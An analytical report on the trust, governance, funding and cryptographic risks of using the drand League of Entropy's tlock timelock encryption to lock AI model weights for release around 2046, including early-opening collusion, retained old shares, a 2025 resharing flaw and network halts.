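Kudelski runs one of the League's nodes, according to Pelissier's (2023) post on the company's blog, *Announcing a timelocked responsible disclosure*, so it is not a complete outsider. That is no reason to doubt the findings, and the company did publish an embarrassing bug. But a supplier who wanted a fully independent opinion would have to commission another review. That review would also be more up to date, because the developers were still changing the Go version in October 2024. A separate Rust version, which can exchange files with the other two, has not been audited, according to Docs.rs' *tlock_age*.

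Kudelski Security's *Releasing a timelocked responsible disclosure* (2023) describes a bug in the tle program that turned very long durations, such as 292,277,024,627 years, into negative numbers. The program then locked the file to round 1, whose signature was already public, so anyone could open it immediately. No honest user would choose such a duration, but an attacker who could set the unlock date on someone else's server could make it publish its data immediately. The developers fixed this in tlock, although the underlying error was in Go's standard date function. Users can catch such mistakes by checking the round number after "tlock" in the encrypted file's header, which must be 235191412 for a file that should open on 1 January 2046.

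The drand team says the scheme's security depends partly on the honesty of the League's operators, which a review of tlock's code cannot verify.

### No cancellation, and no chosen reader

After handing over a locked file, the supplier could cancel the release only by finding and destroying every copy. Gailly and colleagues describe a case where the sender can make the release harmless instead. Someone who locks the key to a digital wallet, as a kind of will, can move the money elsewhere before the release date. A supplier has no comparable way to make released weights worthless.

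The supplier also cannot attach conditions, such as having the file open only if the company has gone bankrupt, because quicknet signs only round numbers. Mathematically, a committee could agree to sign a sentence describing a condition once that condition held, and the signature would open every file locked to that sentence. Gailly and colleagues sketch such a service, but somebody would have to judge whether the condition had been met.

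Once the date arrives, anyone with a copy of the file can open it, including a thief or a competitor. To restrict who can read it, Gailly and colleagues recommend first encrypting the data with another tool, for example with a passphrase, and then running the result through tlock. The supplier could encrypt the weights with the partner's public key and timelock the result. In 2046 a competitor with a stolen copy could remove the timelock, but would still need the partner's private key to read the weights.

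This arrangement is risky for the partner, which must keep its private key safe for twenty years. If the supplier uses a passphrase instead, the partner should insist on getting it at the start, because the supplier could otherwise block the release by withholding it. The inner layer also prevents dishonest League operators from reading the weights on their own, but it doesn't protect the supplier if those operators collude with the partner, who has the inner key.

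Anyone with the round signature can open the file without contacting the League. A partner could carry the signature on a memory stick to a computer that has never been online.

Each signature opens only the files for its own round, so a later signature cannot open a file locked to an earlier round. Baird, Mukherjee and Sinha (2021) call this a "fatal flaw" of timelocks based on identity-based encryption. A partner that waits until 2050 to open a file locked to 2046 still needs the signature from 2046, so somebody has to save it when it appears.

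The partner should also keep a copy of the software. Version 1.0.0 of tlock changed a detail of the arithmetic, so people who locked files on the test network before that release need the old program to open them.

### Uses so far

Kudelski used tlock for its report on the date bug. Pelissier published the locked report on 9 January 2023, and it opened 45 days later, on 23 February. Security researchers often give a software maker some weeks to fix a flaw before disclosing it, and a timelock assures both sides that publication will happen on the agreed day. Pelissier locked the report using drand's test network because the League had no main network for timelock encryption yet.

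Bittensor, a blockchain that pays people for work on AI, uses tlock continually. Participants called validators rate the work of others, and the ratings decide who gets paid. (Bittensor calls these ratings "weights", but they are unrelated to the weights of an AI model.) Bittensor's *Commit Reveal* explains that some validators could avoid the work of rating by copying ratings that others had published. The software therefore locks each validator's ratings until a later drand round, by which time they should be too old to be worth copying. In an earlier version, validators revealed their hidden ratings by hand, so a validator could see the others' ratings and then decide not to reveal its own, which tlock prevents.

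According to Bittensor's *commit_reveal_period*, the ratings stay hidden for about 72 minutes by default. Subnetwork owners can extend this up to a hundredfold, to five days.

Other uses are mostly proposals. drand suggests voting, games and passing on passwords after death, and in March 2025 it published a guide to building auctions in which all bids open together at the deadline. In their conference slides, Gailly and colleagues also mention ransomware that lets its victims choose between paying now and waiting for the key. The same slides give 120 days as tle's default duration. Quicknet started in August 2023, so no file locked on it for more than about three years can have reached its opening date yet.

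## Who runs the drand nodes and who pays for them

The League of Entropy started on 17 June 2019 with five founders: Cloudflare, the security company Kudelski Security, the University of Chile, the Swiss technical university EPFL, and Protocol Labs, the company that created Filecoin. Nicolas Gailly, later one of tlock's designers, developed the first version of the drand software in a laboratory at EPFL.

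For the first year the network was an experiment. On 10 August 2020 the members launched an upgraded version for continuous public use, with Filecoin as its first production user. League of Entropy (2020) named 14 members then. Kudelski Security said it was providing three sources of randomness, which suggests a single member could run several nodes.

The members talked about lotteries, elections and blockchains, all of which need a random value soon. The League's main network has supported timelock encryption only since March 2023, so an organisation that joined in 2020 did not sign up to keep a secret for decades, and its reasons for taking part may not last that long.

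### The operators

The table groups the organisations that the League, drand or Randamu has announced as members since 2019. Randamu, the company that took over drand's maintenance from Protocol Labs, closed in early 2026.

| Kind | Announced members |
|---|---|
| Universities and research centres | EPFL and its Center for Digital Trust (Switzerland), Lucerne University of Applied Sciences and Arts (Switzerland), University of Chile, University College London, Universitat Politècnica de Catalunya (Spain), Chengdu University of Information Technology (China), IC3 (a blockchain research group based in the US) |
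| Internet and security companies | Cloudflare (US), Kudelski Security (Switzerland), PTisp (Portugal) |
| Blockchain and data-storage companies | Protocol Labs (US), cLabs (US), Tierion (US), ChainSafe (Canada), Automata Network (Singapore), StorSwift (China), IPFSForce (China), ZKV (UK), Tangle Network |
| Non-profit organisations | Ethereum Foundation (Switzerland), Quantum Resistant Ledger Foundation, Emerald Onion (US) |

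That makes 23 names, but according to drand's *Join us as a partner!*, the League now has only 15 organisations. drand divides its partners into main network members, prospective members on a test network, and alumni. Several of the 23 must therefore have left or never got past the test network.

The newest members are mostly universities. According to drand's press list, the Lucerne university joined in March 2025, the same month Randamu published *ZKV Joins the League of Entropy to Strengthen the Global Network*. Randamu (2025) announced on 1 July that the Chengdu university would host a node, and Randamu (2025) announced on 9 July that the Barcelona university had set one up. Universities tend to outlive start-ups, which is encouraging for anyone locking a file for twenty years, but a university's node may depend on one research group or one interested researcher.

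The League of Entropy's undated website has 24 member entries. Eight are wholly or partly in the United States, six in Switzerland and three in China. The other seven are in Singapore, Germany, South Africa, Portugal, the United Kingdom, Chile and France. The entries include organisations that joined any of the League's networks, and some may only run relays, which are servers that pass on finished signatures and hold no shares. Even so, more than half of the entries are in two countries, which matters if a government tries to compel operators to cooperate.

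### How many nodes, and what threshold

The League has grown and shrunk over the years, and its published figures sometimes count organisations and sometimes nodes.

| Date | Organisations | Nodes | Threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2019 | 5 founders | – | – |
| August 2020 | 14 | – | – |
| Around August 2021 | 16 | – | – |
| Early 2023 | 17 (in March) | 23 | 13 |
| October 2023 | 18 | 22 | 12 |
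| July 2026 | 15 | no figure found | no figure found |

The 2021 figure comes from a post drand published about a year after the production launch. The March 2023 figure comes from drand's announcement welcoming Automata Network as the 17th member.

In October 2023, 18 organisations ran 22 nodes. A signature needed twelve nodes, and eight organisations could have controlled that many if those with several nodes had colluded with a few of the others. A supplier who wants to know how many parties must conspire to open a file early should therefore count organisations, because the threshold of twelve nodes overstates the number.

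No recent source seems to give the current number of nodes or the threshold. If each of the 15 organisations ran one node, the threshold would have to be at least eight, because drand requires more than half. If each ran several, the threshold would be higher. An outsider cannot work out the threshold from the signatures or the chain hash. The supplier would have to ask an operator, and the answer could change at the next resharing.

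The League probably did shrink from 18 organisations to 15, although it may have counted them differently each time. If it did shrink, it lost more members than it gained while Randamu was actively recruiting.

### Joining, voting and leaving

An organisation that wants to run a node fills in a form or sends an email, and a member of the League replies. Applicants must have experience running critical infrastructure. They first run a node on the test network to show that they can do so reliably, and move to the main network if the members are satisfied.

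According to drand's *QRL joins The League of Entropy* (2021), the League evaluates candidates, votes on them and brings them in every quarter. The Quantum Resistant Ledger, a blockchain project designed to withstand quantum computers, joined on 16 December 2020. Operators join and leave at a resharing, and those who leave may still have their old shares.

The League does not seem to have published its voting rules, so it is unclear what majority a candidate needs or whether an organisation with three nodes has three votes. When Protocol Labs moved the drand team into Randamu, the team planned to put the new arrangement to a vote in "loe-governance", a Slack channel. Operators voted to close fastnet. A partner waiting for a file to open in 2046 has no vote in such decisions and may not hear about them.

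For 2026, the League of Entropy committed to one resharing per quarter as part of a grant application. At that rate there will be about 80 resharings before 2046, and each one needs at least a threshold of the old nodes. The operators used to arrange a call for every resharing, sometimes at awkward hours. In *Announcing Randamu!*, the post introducing the new company, Romailler, McClurg and colleagues promised that drand 2.0 would let operators take part at different times. This makes it more likely that volunteers in distant time zones will keep taking part for years.

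### What operators have to do

A node needs little computing power. drand's operator guide, *Getting Started*, recommends a machine comparable to one of Amazon's smallest cloud servers, with 8 gigabytes of memory, 32 gigabytes of storage and a connection of one megabit per second. A relay that serves the public needs much more.

Keeping the node secure takes more effort. Operators should isolate it from the public internet and let only other nodes connect to it. They should encrypt its disk, log in with a physical security key and protect their cloud accounts with a second form of identification. If someone breaks in, the operator should tell the others immediately, presumably so they can hold a resharing.

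drand sensibly advises operators to make secure backups of the folder with their keys before events such as a resharing, because a node that loses its share cannot sign. But its guide has no instruction to destroy the backups afterwards, so an operator who follows it could undo part of the protection that resharing provides for timelock encryption.

The League also has few rules to stop nodes from sharing the same hosting or location. The guide calls for diversity, but mainly in how users can fetch random values. Under the guide, members should not distribute their values through another member's delivery network, such as Cloudflare's. There is no limit on how many nodes may use the same cloud provider or sit in the same region. Twelve operators in twelve countries could therefore all rent servers from one American cloud company, and a fault or court order at that company could affect all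 of them.

The League's older website describes the members as unrelated organisations working at "arm's length" from one another. Without figures on where the nodes are hosted, outsiders can't check how separate the machines are.

### From Protocol Labs to Randamu

Protocol Labs employed drand's developers for about four years. It then began changing from one company into a network of companies, and in 2024 it announced that the drand team had become Randamu. Romailler and colleagues told the League to expect little change in the near term. Randamu would maintain the software and continue to look after the network's operations, and Protocol Labs would keep its nodes but have Randamu maintain them. After that, the list of members no longer showed who maintained each node.

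The people stayed largely the same. According to the League of Entropy, Protocol Labs had originally recruited all of Randamu's founders, and Gailly was among the contributors. This continuity helped the software, but it also kept knowledge of how to run drand within a small group whose salaries depended on a start-up.

Randamu hoped to earn money from commercial products built on threshold cryptography, which splits a key among several parties. In November 2024 it announced that it had raised $3.3 million in a round led by Protocol Labs' venture fund (Randamu, 2024). In 2025 it took part in a start-up competition at a cryptocurrency conference and described its fundraising as active.

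The campaign failed. Randamu says in a notice on GitHub that it could not secure the funding to continue and shut down in February 2026. On 20 July 2026 an administrator archived the company's GitHub account, which means nobody maintains its 34 repositories any longer. They include a Rust program for fetching drand's values and blocklock, a timelock tool for blockchains. drand and tlock themselves are in a separate account.

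The network survived the closure, and six months later, in August 2026, Filecoin still described drand as the beacon on which its block production depends. A threshold network ought to survive the loss of its maintainer, because the operators hold the shares and the nodes sign rounds without anyone in charge. But six months is a short test. A network can run for a long time without its developers before a security flaw or an outdated component means someone has to write an update.

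It is also unclear who has maintained Protocol Labs' nodes since Randamu closed. If nobody took them over, the network can now tolerate fewer further failures, and outsiders cannot tell how many fewer without a current node count.

### The association in Zug

Randamu had tried to give the League a more permanent home. In May 2025 it announced the Threshold Association, a non-profit in Zug, Switzerland (Randamu, 2025). Its councils were to certify the reliability and security of operators' nodes, and its committees were to award research grants. The association was also to oversee a new digital token, $DCIPHER, to reward the operators of Randamu's networks for honest and secure work.

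Certification would have helped with the lack of checks on operators. The token could have given them a financial reason to stay, but its value would rise and fall with a cryptocurrency market, making it an unreliable way to support a twenty-year promise. The association's website mentions neither plan.

On that undated website, the Threshold Association says that it operates and maintains the League of Entropy and develops the drand software. The site doesn't name any officers or members, and it contains no statutes or accounts. Swiss law requires an association to have written statutes but does not generally require it to publish them. Unlike Randamu, the association doesn't need to make a profit to continue, which is a clear advantage. It is not known whether it has staff or money of its own.

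So the association now claims responsibility, and a few people from the former drand team probably still do the work. Randamu's closing notice directs enquiries to drand's website, which suggests somebody there answers them.

None of this seems to bind the operators. In 2020 the League announced "collaborative governance", but no public charter or contract obliges an operator to keep its node running, give notice before leaving or delete old shares. drand's guide makes recommendations but sets no penalty for ignoring them. An operator that switched off its node would apparently owe nothing to a partner with a locked file, and the partner would have no contract under which to sue the League or the association.

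### Filecoin's money and Filecoin's needs

Filecoin now pays for drand's maintenance. In March, *Filecoin ProPGF Batch 2 (General Track)* (Rekhan and Daniels, 2026) announced a $120,000 grant to the "Drand Team" for operating and maintaining drand. In August, Filecoin (2026) announced another $31,000 for relays and quarterly resharing until December 2026. If the second grant is in addition to the first, the total for the year is $151,000.

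The August grant is listed under "Drand by Randamu", although Randamu had closed six months before. The name may be left over from an earlier stage of the project. Recipients have to sign an agreement and pass a business identity check before they are paid, so a legal entity should be receiving the money, but the announcement does not identify one.

Both grants come from the Protocol Labs Filecoin Impact Fund, which now pays for drand's maintenance. Protocol Labs co-founded the League, employed the drand team and led the investment in Randamu. For seven years drand's upkeep has depended largely on Protocol Labs and the projects around it, even while more than a dozen independent organisations shared the master key.

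Other operators have ties to Filecoin. In the March round, ChainSafe received $642,000 and StorSwift $78,000 for work on Filecoin software and test networks, not for running drand nodes. But if Filecoin collapsed, drand would lose its known source of maintenance money, and at least two of the League's announced members would lose income at the same time.

Filecoin has a strong reason to keep paying, because it needs drand to produce blocks. Its grant committee classes randomness as "essential", meaning that at least one healthy version of it must always exist. Bittensor also relies on drand, but there is no public sign that it contributes to the costs. The League provides its random values for free, so it has no income from users.

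Twenty years of funding at the 2026 rate would cost about $3 million, not counting what the operators spend on their own nodes. That is a little less than investors put into Randamu in a single round, and a group of AI companies or governments could easily afford it. But the known funding ends in December 2026, and Filecoin is replacing its general funding rounds with separate programmes for different kinds of work, so the drand team will have to apply under a new system.

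Filecoin needs a fresh random value for its next block, and with a software upgrade it could get that value from a new drand network or a different beacon. Someone with a file locked to a quicknet round doesn't have that option, because no replacement could open the file.

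## Early opening: what a threshold of operators could do

A file locked to a quicknet round depends on quicknet's master key until the day it opens. Anyone who can use a threshold of the key's shares before then can open the file. The examples below use the figures from October 2023, when the threshold was 12 of 22 nodes.

### One signature or the master key

Twelve dishonest nodes could sign a single future round in the usual way. For example, they could sign round 235,191,412, whose signature quicknet would otherwise publish on 1 January 2046. That signature would open every file locked to that round, but no others. The operators wouldn't have to show their shares to anyone, including each other.

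They could also pool their shares and compute the master key, as any two nodes could in the toy network. The master key is a 32-byte number, and anyone who has it can sign any quicknet round on a laptop without the operators' help. The operators could never revoke it, because resharing leaves the master key unchanged. A copy made in 2027 would still work in 2045, even on files that people locked after 2027.

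A threshold of shares also reveals all the other shares. In the toy network, nodes 1 and 3 hold the shares 9 and 4, which fix the line 5 + 4x. Its value at x = 2 is node 2's share, 0. In *Accountability for Misbehavior in Threshold Decryption via Threshold Traitor Tracing*, Boneh, Partap and Rotem point out that colluders could frame innocent parties by selling those parties' shares. If somebody found a set of quicknet shares for sale, they could not tell from the shares who had sold them.

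The signature is useless without a copy of the locked file. The partner has one, so the most obvious person to seek an early signature is the partner or someone who has stolen the partner's copy.

### Why nobody would notice

The standard drand software won't sign a round before its time, but a dishonest operator can copy his share to another computer and do the multiplication there, while his unmodified node goes on signing a round every three seconds. The copying is easy. According to older drand installation notes, the software saves files such as the node's long-term key pair in an ordinary folder in the user's home directory.

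Early opening would not change the public record either. Each round has only one valid signature, so a signature computed early is identical to the one the League publishes on the scheduled date. It does not show when it was first computed or which nodes took part. *Collusion-Deterrent Threshold Information Escrow* (Mangipudi, Lu and colleagues, 2021) describes "premature and undetectable unlocking" as a weakness of timed-release services that rely on a group of agents.

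If the weights appeared on the internet in 2031, the supplier would know there had been a leak, but it could have come from the League, the supplier's own staff or the computer that encrypted the file. If a buyer ran the model privately, the supplier might never have reason to suspect a leak.

Whoever receives an early signature is best placed to expose the operators. Only a threshold of shares can produce a valid signature on a round that is years away, and anyone can check it against the public key. *Breaking Omertà* (Kelkar, Ganesh and colleagues, 2025) shows how the recipient could use a zero-knowledge proof to prove that he has such a signature without revealing it. This is useful for tlock because publishing the signature would let anyone decrypt every file locked to that round.

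The proof doesn't identify the nodes responsible, and it can't distinguish operators who sold their help from operators whose shares were stolen. Having the signature is also proof only until quicknet publishes it, because after that everyone has it.

### How someone could reach the threshold

Someone might pay operators to cheat. Boneh and colleagues call such an offer a "risk-free profit" if nobody can trace the leak. A buyer who valued a set of weights at $120 million could offer up to $10 million for each of twelve partial signatures. By comparison, the known grants for maintaining drand in 2026 come to at most $151,000.

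In other systems, a buyer would have reason to distrust dishonest operators who offered to decrypt a message for him because, as Boneh and colleagues note, they would see it first and could use it themselves. This is less of a problem with tlock, because the operators supply only a signature and don't need the file. The buyer's main difficulty is that he must approach several organisations, at least eight on the 2023 figures, and any of them could report him.

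An intruder could obtain shares without the operators' consent, either by breaking into nodes separately or by attacking a cloud company that hosts several of them. In drand's threat model, the intruder also gets the long-term private key that each compromised node uses to identify itself to the others. If the operator cleans up after a break-in but keeps the same key, the intruder may be able to pose as the node at the next resharing and collect its new share.

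Governments could try to use legal orders to make operators sign a future round. If each member entry on the League's website stood for one node, orders in the United States and Switzerland alone would cover a majority of nodes. It is unclear whether a court in either country could force an operator to comply. There seems to be no public case of one trying, but an operator under a secrecy order could not disclose it. Having operators in many countries protects against such orders more than having many nodes does.

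One person or government could also secretly control several members. An attacker who only added front organisations to a group of 15 honest operators with one node each would need 16 fronts, because adding nodes raises the threshold. If the fronts replaced departing members, keeping the total at 15, eight would be enough. Sixteen unfamiliar applicants would look odd, but eight spread over twenty years might not, since the group has announced 23 members and now has 15.

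The attacker could also buy existing members, several of which are small companies. drand (2020) called it a key requirement that no single entity keep complete control of the network. But the League doesn't seem to have published any rule for checking who owns its members or for holding a new vote when one is sold.

All these methods require many accomplices, break-ins, orders or front organisations. But a flaw in the software that every node runs could let a single dishonest operator open files early, and drand's software had such a flaw for about eight months.

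### The flaw found in February 2025

A drand node receives messages over three connections: a public one for people fetching random values, a private one for other operators' nodes, and a local one for commands from its own operator. Version 2 of the software, released in June 2024, mistakenly accepted operators' resharing commands over the private connection, so one operator could send them to everyone else's nodes.

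McClurg's *drand v2.0 security post-mortem* explains that a dishonest operator could have used this to start one resharing after another, accepting the new terms on the other operators' behalf. Each time, he could have removed some nodes and lowered the threshold, until his own nodes were enough to recover the master key. He could then have opened every file locked to the network, whatever its date.

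A member of the League from StorSwift, a Chinese data-storage company, reported the problem on 18 February 2025. He had been studying the code closely because he was writing a separate version of drand in another programming language, Rust. Randamu, which maintained drand at the time, released a corrected version, 2.1.0, the next day and began distributing it to the operators.

McClurg says nobody exploited the flaw on any major installation, because an attack would have been "loud and immediately obvious". This is a good argument, because drand requires a threshold of more than half the nodes. An attacker with one node would have had to remove all the others, whose operators would have seen them drop out. Still, the argument relies on people having noticed nothing unusual, and no outside investigation seems to have checked the operators' logs.

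The flaw got through even though the developers had reviewed every line of the roughly 70,000-line rewrite and outside experts had audited the changes to the cryptography. The mistake was in the supporting code. McClurg promised no more rewrites on that scale, since drand was now "feature complete". He also hoped to raise money for further audits and for rewards to people who report bugs, but he had not managed to fund the rewards, and Randamu closed a year later.

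A second version of the software would help, because a flaw in one version would not affect every node. It is unclear whether any operator on the main network runs StorSwift's version.

Flaws in shared-key software can also prevent a timelocked file from opening at all. Trail of Bits' *Breaking the shared key in threshold signature schemes* (2024) describes how one participant in a key generation could secretly choose a threshold higher than the number of participants. Nobody could then produce signatures with the key, including the one needed to decrypt the file.

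### Old shares

Resharing stops an intruder who gathers shares slowly, because shares from different committees can't be combined to recover the master key. But if operators keep their old shares, a threshold of shares from any one past committee still gives the master key, as in the toy network.

With quarterly resharing, about 80 committees will hold shares of the key while a file is locked from 2026 to 2046. Shares from earlier committees, back to 2023, could also open it. To prevent early opening, enough nodes in every committee must delete their shares. In a committee of 22 nodes with a threshold of 12, at least 11 must do so, because ten deletions would leave 12 usable shares. Eighty committees of that size would need at least 880 deletions. If too few nodes in any one committee delete their shares, anyone who collects enough of the remaining ones can open the file.

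Deleting a share means deleting every copy, including the backups that drand advises operators to make and any that a hosting company makes automatically. An operator can believe that a share is gone when a copy is still on an old disk.

Backups also let a thief collect shares slowly, which resharing was supposed to prevent. Suppose he steals one operator's archive in 2030 and another's in 2037, and both contain shares from the spring of 2027. Those two shares can be combined because they come from the same committee. He can keep collecting that committee's shares until he reaches the threshold, and no later resharing will make them useless.

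Outsiders can't check whether an operator has deleted its share, because an operator that shows an auditor an empty folder could still have a copy elsewhere. Operators could keep shares in chips designed never to release them, but they would then have to trust the chips' manufacturer. drand says that the League's members would delete their keys if the network shut down, but users have to take this on trust too.

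The people who hold old shares may also change their minds, or the shares may pass to someone else. An operator that was honest in 2027 may be bankrupt by 2040, and whoever bought its assets may own its old disks.

More resharing may not always make a long lock safer. If the same operators stayed for twenty years and none of them deleted their old shares, a thief would be about as well off after 80 quarterly resharings as if the League had never reshared. As members come and go, more organisations will have held shares. Quarterly resharing is still worthwhile, because it limits the time an intruder has to attack the running nodes.

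The risk of early opening also depends on the smallest committee a network has ever had. If quicknet ever shrank to nine nodes with a threshold of five, five shares kept from that period would always be enough to open files early, even if the League later grew to fifty nodes. The League has voted to shrink a committee before. In 2023, while winding down fastnet, it chose to run that network on fewer than its 21 nodes, according to Randamu's *fastnet to be sunset long live quicknet*.

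### The case for trusting the operators

drand's main answer is that a threshold of its operators is unlikely to conspire. In 2020 it said that the network's strength came from the number and diversity of its nodes. Its page on timelock encryption says that the size of quicknet's first committee minimised the risk. The League's universities, internet companies and competing blockchain firms also have little in common. Some of them sell security or trust for a living, and a proven leak would cost them far more than their unpaid work for the League is worth.

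There is also no known case of anyone obtaining a quicknet signature early. This is only weak evidence that it hasn't happened. A secret shared by eight organisations is hard to keep, but a successful early opening would leave no trace in the public record.

Other developers accept the same assumption. According to future-drand, an independent tool from August 2026 for using drand's random values on blockchains, those values are safe "unless a threshold of League of Entropy operators collude". But its users can follow the recommendations and commit to a value as little as 19 seconds ahead, and operators who are safe to rely on for that long may not be safe to rely on for twenty years. If operators began colluding in 2040, they couldn't change a coin toss from 2026, but they could open a file locked in 2026 for twenty years.

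Likewise, reputation protects the supplier only while an operator has a reputation to lose and could be caught, and neither is true of a former member that has closed down.

### Research on catching and punishing colluders

Cryptographers have tried to make servers that sell their shares easier to catch. In *Traceable Secret Sharing*, Boneh, Partap and Rotem (2024) consider a group of servers, smaller than the threshold, that offers its shares for sale. The sellers might build a program that contains their shares and reveals the secret once the buyer adds the missing ones. With a traceable scheme, an investigator can work out whose shares the program contains by running it, without looking inside. But Goyal, Jain and Partap (2025), in *Traceable Secret Sharing Revisited*, report that sellers can easily build programs that defeat the tracing in all earlier schemes.

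This kind of tracing is of little use for a timelock, where the dangerous group is one that has reached the threshold. *Traceable Quantum Secret Sharing* (2026) explains, for its own variant, that such a group can reconstruct the secret and leak that instead, which leaves nothing useful to trace.

The work by Boneh and colleagues on threshold decryption covers colluding groups above the threshold. If such a group sells a program that decrypts messages, an investigator can feed it specially prepared messages and identify at least one of the sellers. The sellers can avoid this by keeping the program and decrypting messages for customers, since they can shut down as soon as a request looks suspicious. Colluding drand operators could avoid identification even more easily by selling a single signature, which doesn't show which nodes cheated because any twelve nodes would have produced the same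 one.

*Traceable Verifiable Random Functions* (Boneh, Partap and Rotem, 2025) is the closest work to drand's situation. Boneh, Partap and Rotem say nobody had previously studied how to hold participants accountable for leaking shares in the kind of function that randomness beacons use. Their solution can trace a program that computes the beacon's values, but it uses Paillier encryption, an older public-key system. drand could not adopt it for quicknet, because tlock depends on BLS signatures and existing files depend on quicknet's current key. Kelkar and colleagues say their method of proving a leak doesn't work with the Paillier-based design, because nobody can check that design's outputs without additional evidence.

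Another line of research rewards colluders for betraying each other. In the scheme by Mangipudi and colleagues, every agent pays a deposit in cryptocurrency and gets it back when the message opens on time. If agents decrypt the message early, at least one of them obtains a secret that lets it take the others' deposits. *Secret Sharing with Snitching*, by Dziembowski, Faust and colleagues, uses calculations that one machine can do efficiently but that several machines can't split between them if their owners distrust each other. To recover the secret, colluders have to let one of them learn enough to prove the collusion.

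Kelkar and colleagues point out that colluders can respond with deposits of their own, by all paying into an automatic contract before they cheat that destroys the money if anyone informs. They prove that no reward scheme can withstand this if the colluders' deposits are large enough. Their best scheme works until those deposits reach roughly t − 1 times the official ones, where t is the threshold. With a threshold of twelve, each colluder would have to risk about eleven times the official deposit.

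The paper names drand as a possible use and suggests that customers of a beacon buy insurance. A customer states how much it could lose, W, and each committee member deposits an additional W/t. For weights worth $120 million and a threshold of 12, each node would have to deposit $10 million, possibly for twenty years, and 22 nodes would deposit $220 million in total. No university would agree to that for a service it provides for free. The customer must also be able to estimate its loss, and Kelkar and colleagues doubt that good schemes are possible when the loss can change suddenly.

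They are more optimistic about a permanent service with occasional customers. The operators would leave their deposits in place indefinitely, so they could silence a dishonest customer only by holding his deposit indefinitely too, and few customers would accept this. A timelock weakens this argument because proof of an early signature is worthless after the release date, so the operators could return the customer's deposit then.

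drand's published documents describe none of these protections. Its nodes hold ordinary shares that nobody can trace, and its operators pay no deposits. The proof of an early signature would work on quicknet as it is, because anyone can already check a BLS signature, but nobody has set up a fund to reward the person who provides one. A supplier could offer a reward itself. If the reward were large, though, the operators might sign the round early just to collect it, which is why the research schemes pay informers out of the colluders' own deposits.

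## Non-release: what happens if the network stops

A file stays locked if nobody signs its round, so a partner can lose the promised weights even if no operator cheats. If the nodes stop signing but the operators still have their shares, the network has halted, and the missing signatures can still arrive late. If too many shares are permanently lost, the network has dissolved, and the signatures will never arrive. At first, users can't tell which has happened.

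On the October 2023 figures of 22 nodes and a threshold of 12, quicknet would halt if eleven nodes went offline, because the remaining eleven would be one short of the threshold. The halt would be permanent if eleven shares and all their backups were lost.

### Catching up after a halt

At the start of each round, a node checks whether it has the previous round's signature. If it doesn't, it requests the signature from the other nodes and continues once it has a copy. If none of them has it, the network has stalled, and the node keeps sending out its partial signature for the missing round until enough others do the same.

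Once a threshold of nodes is back, they sign the missed rounds in order until they catch up. The drand specification gives the example of a network with 30-second rounds that stops for 70 seconds after round 2. It misses rounds 3 and 4, signs both when the nodes return, and then waits for the scheduled time of round 5. The software stores a signature only if it already has the previous one, so the record has no gaps.

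Quicknet needs longer to catch up because its rounds are close together. Its catch-up period is two seconds, according to Romailler's *fastnet is being sunset, long live quicknet*, so the nodes sign one missed round every two seconds while a new round falls due every three. In six seconds they sign three rounds and two more fall due, so they gain only one. A halt of one day leaves 28,800 missed rounds, which take two days to clear. A file due at the start of that halt would open a day late, and one due at the end would open 16 hours late. No file would be delayed by more than the length of the halt.

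Filecoin's *Drand* explains that after the network stops and catches up, each round still has the same scheduled time as before. A file locked until 1 January 2046 would still need the signature on round 235,191,412, even if the nodes didn't produce it until February.

A delay of a few days makes no difference to someone who has waited twenty years. A halt of several years would be more awkward, because the network, catching up at two seconds a round, would take ten years to recover from a five-year stop. The operators would have to catch up faster or sign the important rounds out of order. Unchained rounds make this mathematically possible, but somebody would have to change the software.

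### What could stop the nodes

An attacker could halt the network by flooding its nodes with internet traffic. According to drand, the halt would last until the attack ended or the operators moved their nodes to other addresses. The attacker would have to stop the targeted nodes from sending any messages, because a node that can still send one occasionally can deliver its partial signature. Operators can make this harder by blocking all traffic except that from other nodes.

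If the attacker also runs a node, he can choose who gets a signature. If he silences ten of the 22 nodes, twelve are left, including his. The other eleven send him their partial signatures while he withholds his own. Only he can then complete the round signature, so he can open that day's files while everyone else waits. His advantage ends when one of the silenced nodes comes back.

Nobody is likely to keep up such an attack for years. Over decades, neglect is the greater danger, and it has already affected the League's test networks. Several of them stopped on 21 February 2024, for a total of about 45 minutes. McClurg (2024), in *Post-mortem following testnet outage on 21st of February*, traces the problem back nine months.

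Twelve nodes took part in the oldest test network's last resharing, in May 2023, with a threshold of seven. Two of them failed to complete it. The blockchain company cLabs then didn't upgrade its node, which lost contact with the rest. At another operator, Ken Labs, a newcomer ran the wrong command and overwrote the node's keys. That mistake and a connection problem stopped the node from working. Eight working nodes remained, one more than the threshold.

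A software update then stopped some of those eight from communicating with each other. The update left encrypting connections to separate programs that each operator ran, but the developers had included a fallback to unencrypted connections to make their own tests easier. Some nodes switched to the fallback while others still expected encryption, so messages between them failed. A corrected version got the network running again. The operators then tried the planned resharing but gave up after running into more bugs. By then it was past midnight for those in Asia.

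It was the second failed attempt in a row, and McClurg apologised to the operators for wasting their time. He pointed out that test networks exist to catch such problems, and the main network was not affected. But volunteers run the main network too, and he admitted that they were tired of resharings. drand 2.0 would give them a week to join each resharing.

A failed resharing doesn't necessarily stop a network. When the League reshared its main network in September 2020, some nodes had trouble receiving their shares and the company Tierion could not join. The service kept running throughout, according to drand's *Mainnet Q3/2020 onboarding ceremony* (2020).

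If resharings keep succeeding, a network can survive losing most of its members. If five of quicknet's 22 nodes disappear, the other 17 can reshare with a threshold of 9. If five more disappear, the remaining 12 can reshare with a threshold of 7, and after another five losses the last 7 can continue with a threshold of 4. The network would have survived 15 departures, whereas without resharing the 11th would have stopped it. However, four dishonest nodes could then open every file early.

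A supplier that regretted its promise, or a government that wanted to prevent the release, might also want to stop the network for good by destroying enough operators' shares. Filecoin's *DRAND* warns that an attacker who breaks the threshold assumption can halt the beacon permanently. On the 2023 figures, the attacker would have to destroy eleven shares and their backups, almost as many shares as they would need to open the file early. They wouldn't need to keep the attack secret afterwards, because the loss would be permanent.

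Old shares could help in such an emergency. If the current committee had too few shares left, twelve members of an earlier 22-node committee who had kept theirs could sign the missing rounds or pass the master key on to a new committee. The forgotten backups that worry a supplier could therefore let the partner open the file. But the League can't plan on this without giving up the protection of deleting old shares.

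### The main network's record

As far as the public record shows, the League's main network has not halted since it started in its present form in July 2020. In October 2023, Romailler wrote that its nodes had published a value every 30 seconds for three years without missing one. McClurg put its uptime at 100% in February 2024. drand's own status page showed 100.0% uptime for the 90 days up to 28 February 2026, the month Randamu closed.

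All of these figures come from the people who maintained the network, and the status page checks it only through three Protocol Labs nodes. But a long halt would have been hard to hide, because Filecoin needs new drand values to produce blocks.

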